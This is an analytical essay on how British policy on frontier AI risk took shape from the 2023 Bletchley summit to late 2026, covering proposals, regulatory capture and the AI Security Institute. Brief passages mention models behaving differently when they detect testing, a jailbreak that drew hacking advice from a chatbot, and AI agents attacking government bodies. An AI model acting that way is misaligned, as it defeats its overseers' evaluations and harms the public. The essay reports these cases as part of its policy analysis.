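If people who feared extinction had controlled the policy, it should resemble what they wanted. Andrea Miotti worked for the campaign group Control AI and the AI company Conjecture, both on the more alarmed side of the community. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) was evidently written for the Bletchley summit, despite its later date, because it treats the summit as still to come. It proposed that governments ban the training of any model with more than about 10^24 calculations, a tenth of the threshold the EU first chose for extra duties. Only a single international consortium could exceed that limit. Companies building dangerous systems below it would have to prove them safe in advance.

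Miotti also said before the summit that the result would be "insufficient" if governments endorsed voluntary measures, relied on companies to govern themselves and let them keep building larger models. This is close to what happened, except that the declaration acknowledged catastrophic risk.

Conjecture's *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* called for a "CERN for AI" based on the Island, the secure facility Hogarth had imagined in the Financial Times. Conjecture was unusually likely to be heard, because it was promoting Hogarth's own idea and he had invested in the company before he became chair of the Taskforce. The government did not adopt the proposal.

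Researchers closer to the companies asked for less but still wanted legal requirements. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) had 24 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper describes self-regulation as an important first step that is unlikely to be enough. It proposes safety standards, registration and reporting duties, and a way to enforce them, possibly through licences. Developers would also assess risks before release and let outside experts examine their models.

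Anthropic and ARC Evals proposed another approach, the "responsible scaling policy", under which a company tests its models for dangerous abilities as they grow and takes precautions according to the results. Miotti noted that the summit's organisers had listed "responsible capabilities scaling" as a discussion topic. Miotti thought it a poor answer to extinction risk because companies would decide for themselves how much risk to accept, and could abandon the policy if they thought a competitor was being reckless.

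| Proposal | Who made it | What the British government did in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Future of Life Institute | Did not adopt it |
| Global cap on computing power | Miotti | Did not adopt it |
| One secure facility for the most powerful AI | Hogarth, Conjecture, Miotti | Did not adopt it |
| Reporting duties or licences for developers | Anderljung and colleagues | Had consulted on a reporting duty in March, but did not legislate |
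| Testing by outside experts | Anderljung and colleagues | Created AISI, with voluntary access to models |
| Companies' own scaling policies | Anthropic, ARC Evals | Discussed them at the summit |

The government adopted the ideas that companies could accept, but not those that would have stopped them or imposed binding rules on them. The safety community therefore seems to have had much more influence on what ministers considered dangerous than on what they were willing to do about it. This pattern fits influence by the companies better than influence by the safety community, but it also fits ministers' existing preference for voluntary measures, which they had expressed in the White Paper.

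### The spread of "frontier AI"

Anderljung and colleagues used "frontier AI" for models that might have dangerous abilities, not only those known to have them, because nobody could reliably predict which models would. They avoided "general-purpose AI", which already had a meaning in the EU's draft AI Act.

The term "frontier AI" was convenient for a government that wanted to act on AI without burdening the whole industry. Ritchie and colleagues explain that it let ministers focus on a handful of models and leave most companies alone. They also report criticism that this approach would centralise power and direct attention to speculative national security threats.

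The paper came out in July 2023. Later that month OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft formed an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and on 7 September the Foundation Model Taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce. By October the term was in the draft text for the summit. Fortune (2023) reported that the European Commission was also pushing for international collaboration on "frontier AI safety".

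These dates are consistent with the government taking the Taskforce's new name from the paper. But the government had already referred to "frontier systems" when it announced the summit on 7 June, a month before the paper appeared. Officials could have seen a draft, because the paper's contributors held a workshop on one, but there is no evidence that they did. They could also have picked up the word "frontier" from the companies or from ordinary talk about the leading edge of a technology. Sunak's list of meetings cannot show where the word came from, because officials may have reworded the list later.

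Even proof that the government borrowed the term from the paper would not show whether it came from the safety community or the companies, because people from both wrote the paper. The best example is Jade Leung, who was one of its six main authors while at OpenAI and had earlier co-written the AI chapter of *Future Proof*. The Taskforce had also been working mainly on safety for about three months by September, so its new name described a policy change that had already happened.

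### What the companies gained

The companies had excellent access to Sunak, as his list of meetings shows. The joint statement from the 24 May meeting already mentioned "voluntary actions that labs are considering" (text discussed on the Effective Altruism Forum under *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*), so the voluntary approach was under discussion from the start.

AI companies were also giving advice in public. On 5 July, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2023) published suggestions for the new body in *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do* and called Hogarth "a savvy technologist". According to Ritchie and colleagues, Clark later praised AISI for working as fast as a technology start-up. By then, the companies respected AISI as a tester and had no new legal duties in Britain.

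Critics call this kind of outcome regulatory capture, which *Brainrot* (2026) defines as regulation moving away from the public interest and towards the interests of particular groups, often the regulated industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) identifies three conditions that make capture more likely: fast innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. All three applied in Britain, where Hogarth had found one frontier AI researcher in the responsible department. Capture can happen without bribery, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. Officials who depend on companies for information may come to see problems as the companies do.

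One version of the charge is that large companies exaggerate the danger to obtain rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. The Citizens accused them of "pulling up the drawbridge". The charge does not describe Britain in 2023, because ministers created no licences or other legal barriers for new firms. The private governance paper also argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for such rules in recent decades.

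The more plausible version is that companies talked about distant dangers and offered voluntary cooperation to avoid binding rules. This matches the outcome, but Sunak's government had already called specific rules for foundation models premature in March 2023, before the companies' warnings had any visible effect on him. A company that only wanted to avoid British regulation could therefore have said nothing. Warning a prime minister about existential threats made regulation more likely, and by February 2024 ministers were predicting that every country would eventually want binding requirements.

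A defender of the capture argument could reply that the companies were thinking about Brussels and Washington, where laws were more likely, and wanted a friendly government to set an example. Their cooperation may also have kept Sunak from legislating. This is quite possible, because he had started to describe dangers that would normally prompt legislation. If so, the companies influenced his choice of remedy more than his decision to treat the risk as a priority.

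Their later behaviour somewhat supports this suspicion. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* notes that Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that regulation was "essential". Fifteen months later, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required documentation and reviews from the largest AI developers. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then said its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". The governor vetoed the bill. This suggests that the companies' general support for regulation did not extend to every proposed law, though a company can sincerely want rules and still dislike a particular bill.

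Critics also point to the people who later went to work for the companies. Matt Clifford joined Anthropic in September 2026. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reported that MPs wanted to know how the government had cleared the conflict of interest with his post as chair of its research agency. McDonald (2026), the science minister, told them that officials had agreed safeguards in August, including that Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic. Clifford decided to step down as chair on 6 September, four days after his new job was announced. openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI* called such moves a "soft" but insidious corruption of public life and proposed a compulsory waiting period.

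At least four people who once worked in or for No 10 have taken jobs at Anthropic, including Clifford, Sunak, Liam Booth-Smith and Logan Graham. This is a good reason for stricter rules, but it is weak evidence about why the government acted in 2023. Clifford took the job three years after the summit, and nobody has shown that he expected it. People interested in frontier AI also have few places to work on it, and some moved the other way, as Leung did when she left OpenAI for the Taskforce.

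### Persuasion and capture

AI safety campaigners tried to persuade the government through public argument, as campaigners in a democracy normally do, which is different from capturing it. The pause letter, the extinction statement and Hogarth's essay were all public, so anyone could dispute them. Ritchie and colleagues describe how the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited the pause letter in the Commons when he argued that companies should have to show that their systems were safe. The charge of capture is harder to dismiss for the companies, which made part of their case in private meetings and stood to gain or lose a great deal from the result.

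Ministers could also hear the same warning from people outside effective altruism. The physicist Stephen Hawking said in 2014 that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", and Hinton and Bengio had more scientific authority on the subject than any campaign group. The safety community still affected how and when politicians heard from them. Hinton and Bengio both signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, which put many scientists' separate worries into one sentence that a press office could use.

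The government asked the companies for their models' weights, which is evidence against the companies controlling it. The Taskforce's advisory board also included the director of GCHQ and two other national security officials, who had their own reasons to worry about cyber attacks and biological weapons. Their presence makes it less likely that a single movement dictated the Taskforce's work. But they joined the board in September, so their membership is no better evidence than Christiano's of why Sunak acted in the spring.

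Some defenders of AI safety institutes argue that the institutes can safely work closely with companies because they study models and give advice, while other agencies make the rules. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) takes this view but accepts that capture is a real concern. The argument only partly answers that concern in Britain, because no other agency had the job of regulating frontier models.

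### Whether extreme risk displaced present harms

The AI Now Institute argues that talk of existential risk in 2023 often overshadowed the harms that companies' AI was already causing, and drew attention away from passing new laws and enforcing existing ones. It adds that interest in extreme risk strengthened governments' relationships with the industry, because most of the resulting safety work was voluntary and led by companies.

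The second point describes the British arrangements fairly well. AI Now claims that industry helped to set testing standards at both the British and American institutes, but the two agreements it cites are the American institute's, with Scale AI and Anthropic. AISI depended on the companies for access, but that does not mean it let them write its tests, and the British negotiators had tried to keep the companies from seeing the test questions.

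It is harder to show that the focus on extreme risk displaced action on present harms in Britain. The White Paper was mainly about present harms, and ministers had declined to give its principles legal force before Sunak spoke publicly about existential threats. Even without any concern about extinction risk, the government might well have passed no law on biased algorithms in 2023. But the focus on extreme risk clearly drew the prime minister's attention away from present harms. He could have devoted a summit and a well-funded research team to discrimination or disinformation instead.

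The Taskforce gave these subjects some attention. Its demonstrations at Bletchley covered societal harm as well as misuse, loss of control and unpredictable progress. Anderljung and colleagues, who did much to popularise the term "frontier AI", also wrote that governments should urgently address the risks of existing systems. AlgorithmWatch, which studies the effects of automated decisions, accepts that long-term risks deserve attention but objects to making AGI the sole focus. This seems a fairer criticism of the summit than the claim that extinction was entirely a distraction.

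### The best-documented form of influence

The movement of people into government is by far the best-documented form of influence. The Taskforce published the names of its advisers, partners and senior recruits, and their previous employers are easy to check. But nearly all of them arrived after Sunak had announced the summit, so their appointments show influence on how the government carried out his decision.

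The wording of the summit announcement is better evidence about the decision itself. It echoes the extinction statement, which shows that the safety community and the companies had together supplied part of the public justification. It is less clear that they supplied the reason, because Sunak had discussed existential threats before the statement came out. The proposals are harder to trace because several groups were recommending outside testing at the same time, and money is the hardest to connect to any minister's decision.

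Showing that policy would have been different without the safety community would require evidence such as a No 10 briefing from before 24 April that relied on the community's work, or an early plan for a summit on ordinary AI governance that officials changed after talking to its members. The most useful document for showing the companies' influence would be a draft reporting duty that ministers dropped after a company objected.

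The United States offers a rough comparison. The same companies lobbied there and Altman made the same public case for regulation, yet Biden required developers to report their largest training runs. The companies' influence therefore probably isn't enough to explain why Britain had no binding requirement. However, Biden already had a law he could use to impose one.

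## What happened after Sunak left office and what it says about the causes

Sunak lost the general election of July 2024, and Britain has since had two Labour prime ministers, Keir Starmer and, from July 2026, Andy Burnham. The priority Sunak gave to frontier AI risk should have faded after he left if it had depended on him alone, but some of it should have lasted if it had become an institution's job or a national interest.

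The change of government is an imperfect test of whether the priority depended on Sunak, because Labour had criticised him for doing too little. Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, had called for binding requirements on AI companies while in opposition. A government that dismissed frontier AI risk would have been a harder test.

### Starmer's focus on growth

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. By mid-2025, ministers had not introduced a bill.

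Starmer talked about AI mostly as a source of growth. Ball (2026) recalls in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that he repeatedly said growth would rely partly on the technology. In January 2025 Starmer adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which aimed for more computing power, more data centres and wider use of AI in public services. The plan was written by Matt Clifford, one of the two men who had prepared the Bletchley summit for Sunak's Conservative government. Clifford may not have changed his mind, since he seems to have started work on the 2023 Taskforce with growth in view.

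Clifford then advised Starmer on AI until the end of July 2025, when he left for personal reasons. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, succeeded him and split her time between No 10 and the institute. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reports that DSIT said her job was to help "unlock the benefits and prepare for the impacts of transformative AI", and linked it to economic growth. When she stepped back in September 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her for building up AISI, but also for an AI deal with Ukraine and for setting up AI Growth Zones across the country.

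Under Starmer, a specialist in extreme risk had direct access to the prime minister, but her job covered much else. The prime minister himself no longer made speeches about extreme risk and summoned other leaders to discuss it. We would expect this change if Sunak's own interest had made the subject a prime ministerial priority.

### The Paris declaration and the new name

In February 2025 Britain and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI Action Summit, which about 60 countries supported, including China. The British government said it agreed with much of the text, but that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

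The institute changed its name from "Safety" to "Security" on 14 February, three days after the Paris summit ended, according to a note on Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*. Kyle said the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crime. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

Critics thought Britain was falling into line with the Trump administration. Vice President JD Vance had just told the Paris summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. The fact-checking charity Full Fact said that refusing to sign risked Britain's credibility on trustworthy AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected to dropping bias from the subjects AISI studies.

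The government's complaint about the declaration was reasonable, since the Paris text was mainly about inclusive and sustainable AI and did little to advance the agenda Britain had promoted at Bletchley. But Britain could have signed and expressed regret about the omissions, as governments often do. Relations with the United States probably also influenced the decision not to sign, though ministers did not give that as a reason.

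The renaming changed less than the critics feared, at least for extreme risk. Bias had never been the institute's main subject, as critics of the Bletchley summit had complained. The institute kept its work on weapons and cyber attacks, along with some research relevant to loss of control. In May 2026 The Star reported that its researchers were studying whether models can detect that they are being tested and then behave differently. The government did not let the institute shrink in the weeks after the Paris summit, which suggests it wanted the institute for more than its diplomatic value.

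### The institute's growth

Funding for the government's work on frontier AI risk has grown since 2023. The AI Security Institute gives its funding as £66 million per financial year, more than three times what Neil Lawrence's figures implied for the Taskforce in 2023.

| | Taskforce and early AISI | AISI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | About £20 million, by Lawrence's account | £66 million |
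| Technical staff | 23 in February 2024 | More than 100 |
| Place in government | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

The Star reported slightly different figures of roughly 100 employees in all and £360 million of government money, without saying over how many years. It also reported that the institute's American counterpart would receive only about $10 million in 2026.

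The testing also continued. The institute's staff found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. One team got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, then told the company how. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it feared people could use it to find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement, whereas in 2023 the Taskforce had spent months just negotiating access.

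AISI had been testing Anthropic's models since 2024, before Sunak became an adviser to the company, and a company worried about cyber attacks had an obvious use for AISI's expertise. The Mythos access therefore need not be explained by Sunak's post or by the former No 10 staff at Anthropic. It does show how much AISI still depends on the companies' goodwill. AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train their best models, The Star reported, and it shares much of its own research only with certain agencies and companies.

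### The people who stayed

Sunak left government in 2024, but many of the people who carried out his policy stayed or returned. Ian Hogarth was still AISI's chair in May 2026. Leung left her two full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

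Henry de Zoete, Sunak's AI adviser and a veteran of the Brexit campaign, made the most surprising return. In March 2026 Starmer's government brought him back as an adviser on investment and AI in DSIT. His official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, says that job ended in August and describes him as director of AISI. Adam Beaumont, a former GCHQ official, was still the institute's interim director in May. De Zoete now leads it with Nate Burnikell, and the two wrote to the prime minister as AISI's directors in November (de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026)).

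Labour had no party reason to choose de Zoete, so ministers presumably valued his experience. But his return makes the years after 2024 a weaker test of whether the policy depended on people who believed in it, because only one of them, Sunak, had gone. If Hogarth, Leung and de Zoete kept the work going because they thought it important, the policy may still have depended on individual conviction, though no longer on the prime minister's.

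### Burnham's reorganisation

Burnham took office with priorities other than AI. Ball lists them as the cost of living, giving power to the regions and paying for social care. Within days, Burnham abolished DSIT and divided its work among other departments.

AISI continued after Sunak left office and moved closer to the centre of power. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) gives that department responsibility for AISI and AI strategy. A new AI Taskforce, which is not a revival of the 2023 one, works in an office that serves the prime minister and the cabinet. Its stated purpose is to run the government's overall AI strategy and unlock opportunities for growth.

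Some observers thought the changes would weaken AI policy. Ball warned that Burnham might have spread AI policy so thinly that nobody could grasp it, and that it was unclear how much of it Narayan would oversee. Narayan did gain the right to attend cabinet, but *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that Burnham has said he had to be persuaded to have a cabinet minister for AI. Burnham could doubt that AI needs its own minister and still worry about the risk, but he does not sound like someone who arrived with Sunak's enthusiasm for the subject.

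### The warning of November 2026

Pressure on the government grew in the autumn. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Reports also emerged that AI agents from American companies had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that by the end of that month Narayan wanted Britain to lead on the threats. Somebody then attacked the Department for Work and Pensions' computer systems, probably with the help of AI tools.

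On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that the world was nearing "a dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out his response. He will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He also wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" under which humans keep control of AI, developers report incidents and independent experts check their work.

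Much of this resembles 2023. Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis two days earlier and planned to speak to Sam Altman. All three had visited Sunak. Burnham offered companies AISI's help with testing and asked them to be open. He also wanted Britain to bring other countries together. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that he needs both the United States and China to do this, a difficulty Sunak also faced.

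But Burnham's warning was stronger. Sunak had called loss of control unlikely, whereas Burnham said it might be approaching. Sunak had relied heavily on the companies and outside scientists. Burnham spoke to the companies too, but he also had a briefing from more than a hundred publicly employed technical staff, which he asked AISI to publish.

The institute has kept the policy going most clearly by giving any prime minister, interested or not, regular evidence about dangerous AI abilities. Its directors, like the heads of any agency, have an interest in their subject remaining important, so their letter is not neutral evidence. But the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions did happen.

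### The missing law

As of early December 2026, Britain still has no law specifically for frontier models. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements. For example, the government has no statutory power to obtain a model for testing, it has no power to stop a release, and developers have no duty to report incidents. The MPs praised AISI but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access, a weakness Clifford had admitted in 2023.

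Ministers have sent mixed signals about changing this. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that Narayan did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. A lawyer told Breese that Narayan was overstating the position, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks being sued by the owners but is not banned from training. Narayan's argument also does not address the main concern, because nearly all the models that worry ministers come from abroad.

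On 12 October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). The government said the same day that it would explore protections against loss of control, and ways to report serious incidents and near misses, through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). That bill mainly protects essential services such as hospitals and water companies. No 10's description of the bill on 30 November mentioned data centres, fines and a duty to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but no duties for developers of frontier models. Khan wrote the next day that Labour was still refusing to commit to new AI laws.

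Three prime ministers from two parties have warned about AI or funded research into its dangers, but none has passed a law on the models themselves. Sunak's refusal to "rush to regulate" was therefore probably not just a personal preference. After he left, the government still wanted investment, the companies still preferred voluntary arrangements, and such a law was still hard to write. The persistence of these three factors does not show which mattered most, in 2023 or since.

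### Survival and origins

The institute's survival is weaker evidence of why Sunak acted. A prime minister could start an institute purely out of personal conviction or for prestige, and either way it could gain the money, staff and useful work to outlast him. His successors would have the same reasons to keep it in both cases.

Rising AI capability would also explain AISI's survival, whatever the original motive for creating it. AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 in under five months (Woollacott, 2026, *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*). Britain's cyber security agency received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Any British government would probably have wanted a body like AISI by then, even if Sunak had never taken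 an interest. Australia opened its own institute in 2026, and the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules somewhat similar to the British approach.

Capability cannot fully explain this, though, for the same reason that ChatGPT cannot fully explain the UK's decision in 2023. The American government faced the same models, and most of their developers were in the United States, yet its institute received a small fraction of AISI's budget. The comparison is rough, because other American agencies may do some of this work, but it suggests that the early money and recruits gave AISI a lasting advantage.

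The period between Starmer's growth plan of January 2025 and the Mythos announcement of April 2026 is the most informative. AISI kept its staff and its access to models, even though the prime minister was mostly occupied with other matters and Washington had turned against talk of AI safety. The summit diplomacy, which had relied on Sunak's personal effort, did much worse. At the Paris summit Britain gave up its leading role, and it did not seriously try to regain it until Burnham took over. This fits the view that frontier risk got so much of a prime minister's time in 2023 because of Sunak's own interest, but it does not show whether he was motivated by fear, ambition or both.
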